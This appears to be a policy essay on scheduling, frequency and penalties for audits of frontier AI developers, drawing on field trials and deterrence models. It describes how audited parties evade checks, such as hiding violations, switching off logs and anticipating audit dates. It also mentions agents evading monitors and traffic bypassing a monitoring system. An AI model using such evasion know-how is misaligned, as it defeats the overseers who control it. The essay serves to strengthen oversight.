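Nobody told the sellers in the predictable group when the inspectors would come, and they had less than a month to work it out. An AI developer with an audit date in its contract knows the date from the start, so the trial may understate the difference between surprise and announced audits.

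### What the sellers learned

The sellers found two ways round the ban. Some hid the hake, often in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban began. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but the inspectors tended to let it pass. Many sellers told the mystery shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" hake.

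Hiding and freezing hake were both rare at the start of September. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected areas were doing one or the other, and after a fourth visit almost all of them were. In markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected group, the shoppers found no hiding or freezing once inspections had begun elsewhere.

An earlier draft of the study broke these numbers down by schedule. Where visits were predictable, the share of stalls offering frozen hake rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second. Hiding was about three and a half times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination of frequency and predictability.

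These tricks also affected what the agency could learn from its own inspections. Inspectors found illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate the mystery shoppers found. Inspections of all kinds reduced the sale of fresh hake on open display by 18 points, but the reduction shrinks to 13 points and is no longer statistically clear when hidden and frozen fish are included. An agency that looked only at the counters would have overestimated its campaign's success.

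Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the sellers' choices with a small model. Let *v* be what a seller earns from a day's illegal hake, *F* the fine and *θ* the seller's estimate of the chance of a visit that day. Hiding the fish costs *c* in lost custom and trouble, and avoids the fine with probability *g* if an inspector comes. The seller's expected gain is then

- *v* − *θF* from selling openly,
- *v* − *θF*(1 − *g*) − *c* from selling with the fish hidden,
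- 0 from not selling hake.

Suppose a seller's hake brings in $40, the fine is $200 and the seller expects a 30% chance of an inspection. Selling openly loses $20 on average, so an inexperienced seller obeys the ban. If hiding the fish costs $5 and works half the time, selling hidden hake gains $5 on average, so an experienced seller breaks the ban. On a day when the seller is sure no inspector will come, selling openly brings in the full $40.

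Each visit therefore deters sales by raising *θ*, because sellers who keep seeing inspectors expect to see more of them. It also encourages sales by raising *g*, because sellers find out where inspectors don't look. An unpredictable schedule stops sellers from finding days on which *θ* is zero, but it doesn't stop them from learning about the coolers.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also explain their most surprising result this way: visiting twice a week did worse than visiting once. Sales were similar under both schedules early in the month, but later the sellers who were visited more often sold more. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that frequent visits backfired because sellers learned faster from them.

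That may be right, but the evidence is much weaker than for predictability. A gap this large between the two frequencies would occur by chance 28% of the time, and the researchers had not planned their tests of learning before the trial. In their simulation, frequent visits do worse only until sellers have learned all the tricks they can. After that, more visits deter more sales, but a one-month trial was too short to test this.

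The comparison of schedules has smaller problems. According to the inspectors' reports, nearly a third of the groups due for inspection never got one. Groups on unpredictable schedules received about 2.7 visits each and the others about 2.4, a difference too small to explain much of the gap in sales. The sellers also seem to have moved their hake to markets and weekdays that the inspectors neglected. That would help explain why predictable visits achieved so little, but the evidence for this shift isn't randomised, because the inspectors partly chose which markets to visit within a group's circuit.

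The Chilean government responded mainly by expanding a campaign of letters, flyers and posters that asked shoppers to respect the ban, which the researchers had tested alongside the inspections. The campaign reduced hake sales by about 13 points at $4.98 per fish, nearly as cheaply as unpredictable inspections, and sellers could not use a cooler to get round it. The agency also started to target the most important markets less predictably, according to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary from the research network that supported the trial.

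### Danish hospitals with nothing at stake

A trial in Denmark found no clear benefit from surprise inspections. Visiting doctors and nurses used to check Danish public hospitals regularly against national quality standards. Physicians complained that preparing for these visits took time away from patients, and the accreditation institute wanted to know whether it should stop announcing the visits.

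Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, recruited 23 of the country's 30 public hospitals and randomly assigned 12 to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. So that hospitals could not tell which group they were in, all of them received a date for a meeting between their managers and the surveyors, and assumed that the survey would take place in the two days before. The surveyors kept to that schedule at the announced hospitals but arrived about three months early at the others.

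The surveyors rated departments on 113 indicators and produced 16,202 usable ratings. The researchers had expected surprise to double the share of ratings that fell short, from 5% to 10%. About 3.5% fell short at the announced hospitals and 4.0% at the unannounced ones. After adjustment for the mix of indicators, the failure rate was 0.6 percentage points higher under surprise (95% confidence interval from 1.3 points lower to 2.5 points higher). If surprise had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about half the time (P = 0.54). A separate analysis of six standards critical to patient safety found no clear difference either.

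This is good evidence that surprise did not uncover a large amount of hidden bad practice, but it does not rule out a moderate amount, because failures were rare to begin with. An extra 2.5 percentage points would raise the failure rate from 3.5% to 6%, an increase a hospital inspector would want to know about.

The more serious problem is that the announced hospitals had little reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect any hospital's accreditation. They acknowledge that managers who already resented the paperwork may have decided not to prepare. If so, neither group prepared, and similar results would be expected. Even outside the trial, a bad survey had no formal financial or organisational consequences, although the public could read the details online.

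The Chilean sellers stood to lose two weeks' earnings. That difference in stakes could explain most of the disagreement between the two trials, but so could the difference between selling fish and providing hospital care. A seller can hide a hake in seconds, but a hospital that has neglected its procedures for handing over patients cannot fix the problem by telling staff to follow them for two days, and some of the Danish indicators covered such habits. The trial cannot separate these explanations.

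An AI developer whose audit results stay confidential and change nothing is in the same position as the Danish hospitals, so removing the notice period would probably reveal little. If a bad result could delay a release, the company would have a reason to prepare for an announced audit, and surprise would matter more. Like the Danish trial, a regulator's low-stakes pilot that found no difference between announced and unannounced audits would not show that surprise is useless when results have consequences.

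### Clean air every sixth day

Under the US Clean Air Act, many air pollution monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a published schedule. Areas that fail the standards face penalties. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data, which also cover the other five days, to study pollution on the days when the monitors were off.

Air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, and it was greatest when pollution was high and cities were most at risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the worst-affected counties tended to have a lot of wood product manufacturing or mining.

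This was not a randomised trial, and Zou did not observe what the same cities would have done under random monitoring. But weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so it is hard to explain why the air would improve every sixth day unless people were responding to the monitoring schedule. The study is strong evidence that people exploit a known schedule when they can change their behaviour for a day at a time and have something to lose.

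Monitoring on random days would help only if the monitors stayed on. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether local governments switched off their air monitors when they expected high pollution. They used the governments' own pollution alerts to identify those times and checked whether monitors stopped working then. They started with a suspicious monitor in Jersey City, then tested more than 1,300 across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI developer that runs its own logging could also switch it off at chosen times. An auditor who picks dates at random should therefore also check the logs for gaps, and whether those gaps coincide with activity the company might not want recorded.

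### Plain clothes on Swiss buses

Surprise can also depend on whether people recognise an inspector who is already there. PostAuto, the largest regional bus operator in Switzerland, lets passengers board without showing a ticket. Its inspectors make spot checks, most in plain clothes and a few in uniform. Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber (2026), in *Visible or Covert?*, analysed 178,686 inspection records from 2025 to see whether plain-clothes or uniformed inspectors caught more people.

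Uniformed inspectors caught 0.156 fewer fare evaders per hour than similar plainclothes inspectors, a gap equal to about 26% of the average of 0.6 per hour. Because uniforms were not assigned at random, Wallimann and colleagues adjusted for differences between bus lines, such as the population of the places they serve, the share of residents there who hold travelcards and the hours inspectors had spent on the line the month before. Differences they could not measure, such as the skill of individual inspectors, may still explain part of the gap. Inspectors wore uniforms in only about 7% of the observations compared.

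Even if the 26% is accurate, it does not show that plain clothes reduce fare evasion. Some passengers who see a uniform may quickly buy a ticket, while others may get off the bus. Buying a ticket is what the company wants, but it also lowers the inspector's count. Both types of inspector checked about the same number of passengers per hour, which fits the idea that uniforms change passengers' behaviour on the spot. The study did not measure how many people travelled without a ticket when no inspector was on board.

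The same ambiguity would affect a comparison of audits at AI developers. If unannounced audits find more violations than announced ones, companies probably prepared for the announced ones. But if a programme of unannounced audits finds fewer violations each year, companies may be behaving better or hiding violations better. Researchers could tell the difference in Chile by using mystery shoppers, and in the pollution study by using satellite data. Auditors cannot observe a company's internal AI systems from outside, so they need evidence that the company cannot prepare, such as logs that staff cannot alter or confidential interviews with employees.

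### What carries over to AI developers

The value of surprise at an AI developer depends first on how quickly the company can tidy up the evidence. A company can clear unread alerts, tighten agents' permissions and extend its monitoring within days, then let all three lapse after the auditors leave, just as air quality worsens the day after a reading. These are closer to the fish case than to the hospital case. A model's habits and the skills of safety staff take longer to change. For an audit of those, the Danish result is probably the better guide, and the auditor may as well announce the visit so that the company can organise for it.

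Inspected parties' ability to learn quickly is a harder problem at an AI developer than in a fish market. Stallholders learned the inspectors' weak points within four visits. A frontier developer has clever staff, keeps records of every audit and is likely to see the same few auditors again. Its staff will notice which systems the auditors open first and which explanations they accept. Random dates do not prevent this, just as they did not stop Chilean inspectors from accepting "frozen" hake. Auditors need to vary what they examine as well as when they come, and to treat a sudden rise in the use of any excuse as a finding in itself. If developers learned that auditors skip anything labelled "test environment", for example, an increase in test environments would be a reason to open some.

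The Chilean result on frequency is a poor reason to audit AI developers less often. Apart from the statistical doubts, it depends on a loophole that stayed open all month. The inspectors kept accepting the story about frozen fish, so each visit confirmed that the trick worked. A company learns less about how to evade audits if the auditors close each loophole when they find it.

Finally, there are very few frontier developers. The Chilean trial inspected 83 groups of sellers and still had margins of error of 16 points or more. Its sellers also heard about inspections elsewhere. At uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected group, 4% of sellers hid or froze their hake. Six companies that hire each other's staff and use the same auditors would presumably pass on such news much faster, so a company without surprise audits would soon stop being a clean comparison.

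A better trial would compare audits within each company, much as Zou compared days in the same places. Suppose six companies each have four audits a year, and a lottery decides which two come with a month's notice. There are six ways to choose two audits out of four, so the lottery has 6^6 = 46,656 possible results, compared with only 20 if it splits the companies into two groups of three. With so many possible results, chance alone would rarely make every surprise audit look worse than every announced one.

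Twenty-four audits are so few that only a large difference would show up clearly. A company that has to be ready for two surprise visits may also be in good order for the two announced ones, so the trial could understate the effect of notice. But if the results had consequences and the companies had a reason to tidy up before announced visits, the trial would provide the first direct evidence about AI developers and cost little more than the audits themselves.

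## Setting the audit rate and the penalty

How often a developer needs auditing depends on the consequences of failing an audit. The Danish hospitals had little to lose from a bad survey, and more surveys would not have changed that. Economists usually start from Gary Becker's 1968 argument about crime, that someone thinking of breaking a rule weighs the gain against the punishment and the chance of being punished. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI models.

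### When a violation pays

Suppose a frontier developer can save *g* = $20 million a year by leaving some of its internal agents unmonitored, although its published safety framework promises to monitor them all. In any year an auditor comes with probability *p*, the audit rate. An auditor who comes finds the violation with probability *d*, the detection probability, and the developer then loses *F*. Its expected loss from the violation is *p* × *d* × *F*, so it does at least as well by complying when

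*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *g*, or *p* ≥ *g*/(*dF*).

If *F* is $200 million and *d* is 0.5, an audit costs a violator $100 million on average. The audit rate then has to be at least 20%, or one audit every five years on average. If *F* is $1 million, no audit rate is enough, because even an audit every year would cost the violator an average of only $500,000 a year, or $1 million with perfect detection.

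The formula assumes that the developer keeps its $20 million even after the auditor finds the violation. If it also has to hand the money back, the required rate in the $200 million example falls slightly, to about 18%. More importantly, a finding may not lead to a penalty, because somebody has to read the report and act on it. If only half of findings lead to a penalty, the required rate doubles from 20% to 40%.

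### What the law can take from a developer

The American state laws are much closer to the $1 million example. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois Act has the same two limits, according to Latham & Watkins. In all three states, the attorney general has to sue to collect the penalty.

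Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

The last column of the table shows the largest gain that each maximum penalty could outweigh, assuming yearly audits that find the violation half the time.

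| Rule | Maximum penalty | Largest gain it outweighs (*p* = 1, *d* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $0.5 million |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $0.5 million, then $1.5 million |
| Illinois Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $0.5 million, then $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €150 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion |
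| White House accord | None | Nothing |

These state penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first penalty is always less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. A developer that ignores its own framework breaks all three laws, but three first penalties come to only $3 million. The total could grow if a court treated each unmonitored project as a separate violation. Under the Illinois limits, it would take 14 violations to reach $40 million, the penalty needed for a yearly audit with *d* = 0.5 to outweigh a gain of $20 million.

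Legislators considered higher figures. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and SB 53 also started at $10 million, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. Even $30 million would have been too little in the example, since half of it is $15 million. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed much larger penalties. For a first violation, the penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and for later ones up to 30%, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the first penalty could have been $100 million, and an audit rate of 40% would have been enough.

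The maximum European fine would also be large enough, but the actual fine may be lower. Before imposing one, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and hear its side. It must also fit the fine to the gravity and duration of the infringement, and the EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel the fine. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a fine of at most €300 million. If it expects to pay a tenth of that, *F* is €30 million, and with *d* = 0.5 no audit rate would make the expected penalty outweigh a gain of €20 million.

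Refusing an audit needs a penalty as well. In the Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill, a developer that fails to have its yearly audit faces the same $1 million and $3 million limits as one that breaks its framework. If a developer expects a truthful report to cost it $50 million in lost business, it saves money by paying $1 million to avoid the report, unless customers take the missing audit as a bad sign. The EU handles this better, because a provider that denies the Commission access to a model risks a fine of up to the full 3%. A contract for unannounced audits should similarly make refusing the auditor cost the developer at least as much as the worst possible finding would.

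### Penalties other than fines

In the formula, *F* is everything the developer loses, and most of that loss could come from outside the courts. The White House accord relies entirely on such losses, since it has no fines.

A delayed release is probably the most powerful of these penalties. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, holding it back for 20 days while the developer repairs its monitoring could cost $200 million. The loss may be smaller if some customers wait, or larger if they sign with a rival. Unlike a fixed fine, the cost of a delay grows with the value of the model, and the delay gives the developer time to fix the problem. But an auditor who knows that one sentence in a report will cost the client $200 million is under great pressure to leave it out, particularly if the client chooses next year's auditor. The length of the delay should also depend on the seriousness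 of the finding, because if every violation brings the same 20 days, a developer that has already committed one loses nothing by committing another.

Large customers could write audits into their contracts. A bank or a government department might reserve the right to leave if its AI supplier fails an audit or refuses one. The supplier would then know roughly what it stood to lose before deciding whether to cut corners. The customer might not leave, however, since moving to another model is expensive and the rival may have failed its audit too.

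Publication, which Illinois will require, is the cheapest penalty to impose, but its effect is the hardest to estimate because the loss depends on how customers react. Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, as The Next Web reported when the powers took effect. For a company with many European customers, that could cost more than the fine.

### An auditor that decides year by year

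So far the audit rate has been fixed in advance. Suppose instead that the auditor decides each year whether an audit is worth doing. An audit costs the auditor *c* = $1 million, and catching a violation is worth *b* = $20 million to it, in reputation or in harm prevented.

If the auditor expects the developer to comply, it saves its million and stays at home. The developer notices and stops monitoring its agents. Now an audit is worthwhile, so the auditor comes back, the developer returns to compliance, and the auditor loses interest again. No settled choice by both sides lasts. The only balance is one in which both are unpredictable. The auditor comes just often enough that the developer gains nothing by violating, and the developer violates just often enough that an audit pays for itself. If *v* is the probability of a violation, then

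*p* = *g*/(*dF*) and *v* = *c*/(*db*).

With the figures above, the auditor audits in 20% of years and the developer violates in 10% of years. Neither has to choose at random, as long as neither can predict what the other will do.

The penalty *F* appears only in the formula for the audit rate. If a legislature doubles the penalty to $400 million, the developer at first complies all the time. The auditor then finds nothing and cuts back until it audits in only 10% of years, when the developer is as tempted to violate as before. The larger fine saves the auditor money but leaves the violation rate at 10%.

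Agarwal and colleagues derive the same result for a pair of AI models, one of which answers questions while the other decides whether to check the answers. Their auditor is also penalised for wrongly accusing the other model. In the example, if every visit to a compliant developer similarly costs the auditor another $2 million in complaints and lost goodwill, the violation rate rises from 10% to 25%, because a violation must be more likely before the auditor will visit.

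Larger fines would reduce violations if the auditor kept part of them, since *b* would then grow with *F*. Illinois rules this out by banning audit fees that depend on the result, and penalties there go into a fund under the attorney general. The ban is sensible because an auditor paid a share of the fines would have a reason to exaggerate, but it means that the auditor needs some other motive to search thoroughly. Even when the yearly visit is compulsory, the auditor decides how many logs to open, and an auditor that expects to find no violations has little reason to keep opening them.

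Real auditors and developers may never reach the balance. Agarwal and colleagues find that the two sides' behaviour does not naturally settle there and could circle around it, with lax years followed by crackdowns. Their remedy is a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards of both models during training, which cut false answers on programming tests by up to 52%. But a regulator cannot retrain companies, and it can change its penalties every few years at best.

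### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

An auditor does much better if it can commit to an audit rate. Suppose it announces that it will audit with a probability slightly above 20%, and keeps to that rate even though it expects to find no violations. The developer now loses on average by violating, so it complies. The table compares this auditor with one that decides each year whether to audit.

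| Situation | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment, original figures | 20% | 10% |
| No commitment, penalty doubled to $400 million | 10% | 10% |
| No commitment, detection raised from 0.5 to 0.8 | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| No commitment, cost of an audit halved | 20% | 5% |
| Commitment, original figures | Just over 20% | 0% |
| Commitment, penalty doubled to $400 million | Just over 10% | 0% |

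With the original figures, commitment eliminates violations with almost the same number of audits. It also makes larger fines more useful, because the auditor can halve its audits without the developer exploiting the change. Eliminating violations depends on the developer calculating correctly, and on figures that the auditor has to guess in practice. A careful auditor would therefore set its rate well above the minimum.

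In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023), Fallah and Jordan study an inspector that commits to both payments and random inspections. A company receives a share of a project's returns, but gets nothing if an accident happens or an inspector finds that it has skipped safety measures. The risk of an accident therefore reduces how often the inspector has to visit. Suppose the company stands to lose $200 million, safety measures cost $20 million, and skipping them leads to an accident 2% of the time. Without inspections, skipping them costs the company only $4 million on average, so it does. If inspections never miss a violation, the inspector has to visit about 8% of the time to make safety worthwhile for the company, compared with 10% if accidents never happened. In this model, no share of the returns can replace inspections when accidents are rare enough.

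It is hard to get the developer to believe the announcement. Suppose a regulator tells six developers that each has a 20% chance of an audit every month, which would require about 14 audits a year. If the budget covers only five, the real monthly chance is about 7%, and the expected loss from a violation is $7 million instead of $20 million. Developers can work this out if the budget is public. Random dates make the problem worse because, as Achim and Knoepfle's model showed, nobody can tell whether a long gap between audits is due to chance or the auditor has stopped auditing.

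Spreading the five audits evenly would not deter a company whose monthly gain is $20 million. The same money would pay for a 20% audit rate at two of the six companies, and those two would comply. Fallah and Jordan find that concentrating audits in this way can be the best use of a limited budget, though a regulator can hardly exempt four frontier developers. When companies differ only in how expensive they are to inspect, the inspector may ignore many of the expensive ones. Companies can therefore benefit from making themselves expensive to inspect, which an AI developer could do by vetting auditors slowly or restricting where they may read and what they may write down.

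Charging the developer for the audit would be better, because obstruction would then save it nothing. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and Illinois can recover a shortfall from earlier years. Neither state uses this money for surprise audits, but such fees would back a promise of audits more reliably than a yearly budget vote. If money is still short, the regulator can limit audits at every company to the rules that matter most. Auditing monitoring and security at a 20% rate would do more than auditing everything at 7%.

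### Looking harder or coming more often

In the deterrence condition, doubling *d* has the same effect as doubling *p*. This does not by itself mean that an auditor can make up for superficial checks by doing more of them.

Suppose a developer has 20 safety controls, such as the monitors on its agents and the locks on its model files, and one of them is faulty. An auditor draws eight at random and, when checking a faulty control, notices the fault 80% of the time. The chance of catching the fault in one audit is 8/20 × 0.8 = 32%. If the fault remains and the auditor makes a new draw each time, the chance of catching it at least once in three audits is 1 − 0.68³, or about 68.6%.

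Now suppose a hurried auditor checks all 20 controls but notices a fault only 30% of the time. The chance of catching the faulty control is 30%, slightly less than with eight careful checks. The hurried auditor also checks two and a half times as many controls, and each check takes up the developer's staff time.

Repeated audits also help less if the auditor's methods miss the same faults every time. The figure of 68.6% assumes that an auditor who misses the fault in March has a fresh 80% chance of noticing it in June. If the methods instead always reveal four faults in five and never reveal the fifth, the chance over three rounds is only slightly lower, at about 63%. After ten rounds, however, it is just below 80% and can't rise above that, whereas fresh chances would have brought it to 98%. Some real faults are like this. For example, an auditor who reads only the alerts from a monitoring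 system will never discover traffic that bypasses the system, as some traffic could at Anthropic.

In practice *d* can be low, as it was for the Chilean inspectors, who found illegal hake about a third as often as the mystery shoppers did. An auditor that can afford either a second visit or a specialist in how agents evade monitors should usually hire the specialist. Better detection also helps an auditor that cannot commit, because it lowers both the violation rate and the number of audits needed.

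### Where the arithmetic stops working

Real developers have to estimate *p*, *d* and *F*, which the examples treat as known, and they act on those estimates. If the audit rate is 20% but managers who have never met an auditor think it is 5%, they expect to lose $5 million and take the $20 million. They may also overestimate their ability to hide things, and so underestimate *d*. Publishing the number of audits and the resulting penalties would help, as would conducting some audits early, before anyone concludes that they never happen.

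A penalty large enough to deter a company may not deter the individual employees who make its decisions. An engineer who turns off a monitor to meet a deadline gets the credit for meeting it, while the company pays the fine a year later, perhaps after the engineer has moved to a competitor. The company therefore has to pass the incentive on to its employees through promotions and discipline, and an auditor can check whether it does.

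Many violations are not deliberate. If a company has a monitoring gap that nobody there knows about, *g* is zero and any penalty satisfies the condition. A penalty may still encourage the company to look for gaps, but a heavy penalty for honest mistakes gives staff a reason to keep quiet about the ones they find. The laws allow for this in part. The EU fines only intentional or negligent infringements, and the Illinois Act exempts false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Setting a much smaller penalty for gaps that a developer reports itself, and keeping the large one for gaps it conceals, would go further.

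The most serious limit of the condition is that it compares the penalty with the developer's gain and leaves out the damage to everyone else. The American laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and after the worst accidents that people worry about, there may be nobody left to collect the fine. Fallah and Jordan represent such harm as an infinite loss, so their inspector never accepts an unsafe project, however much doing so would save on inspections. A violation rate of 10% may be tolerable on Swiss buses, but a regulator should not rely on the threat of a later audit to enforce safeguards against a catastrophe. It has reason to require proof that the safeguards work before the developer may use or release the model.

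### A rate that moves with the results

An auditor also has to decide when to change its rate. The US Department of Transportation has had a rule for this since the 1990s for random drug tests of workers such as truck drivers, pilots and train crews. The department's *Random Drug Testing Program* introduced the rule for several transport agencies at once.

The version for commercial drivers, which FindLaw reproduces, is based on the share of random drug tests across the industry that come back positive. When the required testing rate is 50%, the agency may lower it to 25% if fewer than 1.0% of tests were positive in each of two consecutive years. When the rate is 25%, the agency must raise it back to 50% after a single year at 1.0% or more. Alcohol tests have three levels. A rate of 10% rises to 25% after a year with a violation rate of at least 0.5%, and to 50% after a year with at least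 1.0%. It takes two better years to come down a level.

A rate of 50% means the number of tests in a year equals half the number of drivers. Every driver has the same chance of selection in each draw, including those who have just been tested, so the hazard is constant. If an employer draws an eighth of its drivers every quarter, about 41% will be tested at least once in the year, and some will be tested two or more times. The tests are unannounced, and a selected driver must go to the test site immediately.

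The agencies have both raised and lowered testing rates under the rule. Truck drivers' positive rates were below 1% in 2011 and 2012, but the agency kept the 50% testing rate for another year and did not lower it until 2016, after a third low result, the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported. The testing rate returned to 50% in 2020 and has stayed there, according to CDLLife's *USDOT announces random drug and alcohol test rates for truckers in 2026* (2026). In public transport, the rate fell to 25% in 2007 and went back to 50% for 2019. It remains at 50% because 1.23% of tests were positive in 2023 and 1.24% in 2024, according to the Federal Transit Administration's *Prevention of Alcohol Misuse and Prohibited Drug Use in Transit Operations* (2026). Railway rates differ by group of workers, and the drug-testing rate stays at 50% for mechanical staff and 25% for train crews and track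 workers, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Drug and Alcohol Testing* (2026).

None of this shows that more tests reduce drug use. If anything, the transit figures are discouraging, because the positive rate was still above 1% after five years of testing at the higher rate, though it might have been worse with less testing. The rule is still useful to auditors of AI developers because it commits the agency in advance. The testing rate cannot fall below 25% however good the results are, one bad year is enough to raise it, and officials can decide only whether to lower it.

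Several details would have to change. The transit agency used results from 2017 to set its rate for 2019, and a delay of two years would be far too long for companies that alter their internal systems every few weeks. A threshold of 1% also needs a large number of tests. If six developers have four audits each, a single bad one is already 4% of the total, so the rule would have to count individual logs or controls instead. In a sample of 2,000 logs, 1% is 20 failures. (Estimating the true rate from such a sample takes more care.)

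Poor detection could also make the audit rate too low. If auditors notice half of all violations, a true violation rate of 1.8% is measured as 0.9%, and the audit rate falls when it should rise. An industry-wide audit rate also means careful companies get extra audits because of careless ones. With so few developers, each could have its own rate, but a company would then have more to gain from hiding its violations.

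The deterrence condition should set the lower limit on the audit rate. In the example with a $200 million penalty, the rate might start at 20%, double to 40% after a bad quarter, and return to 20% after a year of good ones. It should not fall below 20% even after five clean years, since the developer may be complying only because that rate is enough to make violations unprofitable.

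## Drawing the dates and keeping them secret

An audit rate is only an average, and an auditor can schedule the same number of audits in several ways. Suppose it can carry out about one unannounced audit of each developer a year and picks the month at random.

### Three ways to draw a date

The simplest draw gives every month the same 1 in 12 chance of an audit. On the first of each month, the auditor could roll a twelve-sided die for each developer and carry out an audit if it shows a 12. Because the hazard is constant, the developer never reaches a month in which it can relax. But each roll is independent, so long gaps are common. The chance of a year without an audit is (11/12)^12, or 35%, and the chance of two such years in a row is (11/12)^24, or 12%. With six developers, there is a 55% chance that at least one goes without an audit for those two years. A regulator would find such a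 gap hard to explain if the developer then had a serious accident.

The auditor could instead draw one month per calendar year. Every developer is then audited once a year, and its audits are never more than 23 months apart. But after its audit, a developer can't be audited again until January, which leaves it an average of five and a half months a year with no chance of an audit. Before the audit, each month that passes without one raises the chance for each remaining month. With *m* months left, the chance of an audit in the next one is 1/*m*, so a developer that reaches December without an audit knows that it will have one that month.

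A hybrid keeps the guaranteed audit and adds a chance, say 1 in 12, of a repeat visit in each later month of the year. The table shows the chance of an audit each month, as the developer would calculate it on the first of that month.

| Month | Constant chance | One date a year, no audit yet | One date a year, audit in April | Hybrid, audit in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
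| February | 8% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| March | 8% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| April | 8% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| May | 8% | 13% | 0% | 8% |
| June | 8% | 14% | 0% | 8% |
| July | 8% | 17% | 0% | 8% |
| August | 8% | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| September | 8% | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| October | 8% | 33% | 0% | 8% |
| November | 8% | 50% | 0% | 8% |
| December | 8% | 100% | 0% | 8% |

The repeat visits add 5.5/12, or 0.46, audits a year, because an average of five and a half months remain after the first visit. An auditor could instead spend the money for these visits on raising the constant chance of an audit to 12% a month.

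| Draw | Audits a year | Lowest monthly chance | Chance of a year without an audit | Chance of two years without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of 1 in 12 | 1 | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| One date a year | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hybrid | 1.46 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant chance, at the hybrid's cost | 1.46 | 12% | 21% | 4% |

For deterrence alone, the option in the last row is the best use of the money, because a developer that plans ahead will cut corners when the risk is lowest. The hybrid gives up some deterrence to guarantee an audit every year, which an auditor may need for other reasons. Illinois, for example, will require an annual audit, and a constant monthly chance of 1 in 12 would leave a developer in breach of that rule about one year in three. The hybrid would satisfy the rule, although in one year out of twelve the guaranteed audit would fall in December, when the developer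 would be expecting it.

Random dates also make the workload uneven. With six developers and a constant monthly chance of an audit for each, about 8% of months have two or more audits, so an auditor with a single team needs a reserve.

### Unannounced but roughly on time

Inspectors arrive at American nursing homes without warning but keep to a rough timetable. The law requires an unannounced inspection of each home at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one, and hardly any come in the first 35 weeks.

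Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, used daily payroll records and patient assessments to measure how hard nursing homes work between inspections. Effort is low just after an inspection and rises as the next one approaches. Patients are more likely to die when effort is low, and changes in the mix of patients do not seem to explain this.

Gandhi and colleagues modelled the homes' behaviour to see what other schedules would do. They estimate that the threat of inspection now saves 886 lives a year, and that the same number of inspections on unpredictable dates would save 10% more. Regulators would have only 2.7% less information about quality in the average week. Each extra inspection would also save 50% more lives if the dates were unpredictable. These figures come from a simulation, since no state has tried such a schedule, but the cycle of slack and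 effort appears in the records.

Inspections are often predictable outside nursing homes too. Gandhi and colleagues examined nine American inspection programmes, including those for mines, medicines and New York restaurants, and in all of them the time since the last visit predicted the next one well. An AI auditor that promises a visit "about once a year" would probably become predictable in the same way unless it draws its dates at random.

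### Random dates that the company can read

Drawing audit dates at random does not surprise a company that sees the dates beforehand. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tests this in a simulation. Every six months, for 12 rounds, a company reports a figure about its system, such as the share of moderation decisions that a social media platform gets right. A dishonest company adds five percentage points to the true figure. An auditor checks four of the 12 reports against the true figure.

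The auditor has to allow for honest sampling error. If *r* is the reported share and *n* the number of cases behind it, the auditor flags a report only when it is wrong by more than

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

For a share of 50% based on 1,000 cases, the allowance is 3.1 points, so if the company exaggerates by five points, the auditor will catch it on the first check.

Burnat and Davidson ran each version 30 times. In one version, the auditor drew its four audit rounds at random but disclosed them. The company told the truth in those four rounds and exaggerated in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it. The auditor did exactly as badly when it audited every third round. When it kept the dates private, it needed 1.3 rounds on average to catch a company that exaggerated in every round, and 2.1 to catch one that guessed at the dates and told the truth in the rounds it had guessed.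 It caught both companies in all 30 runs.

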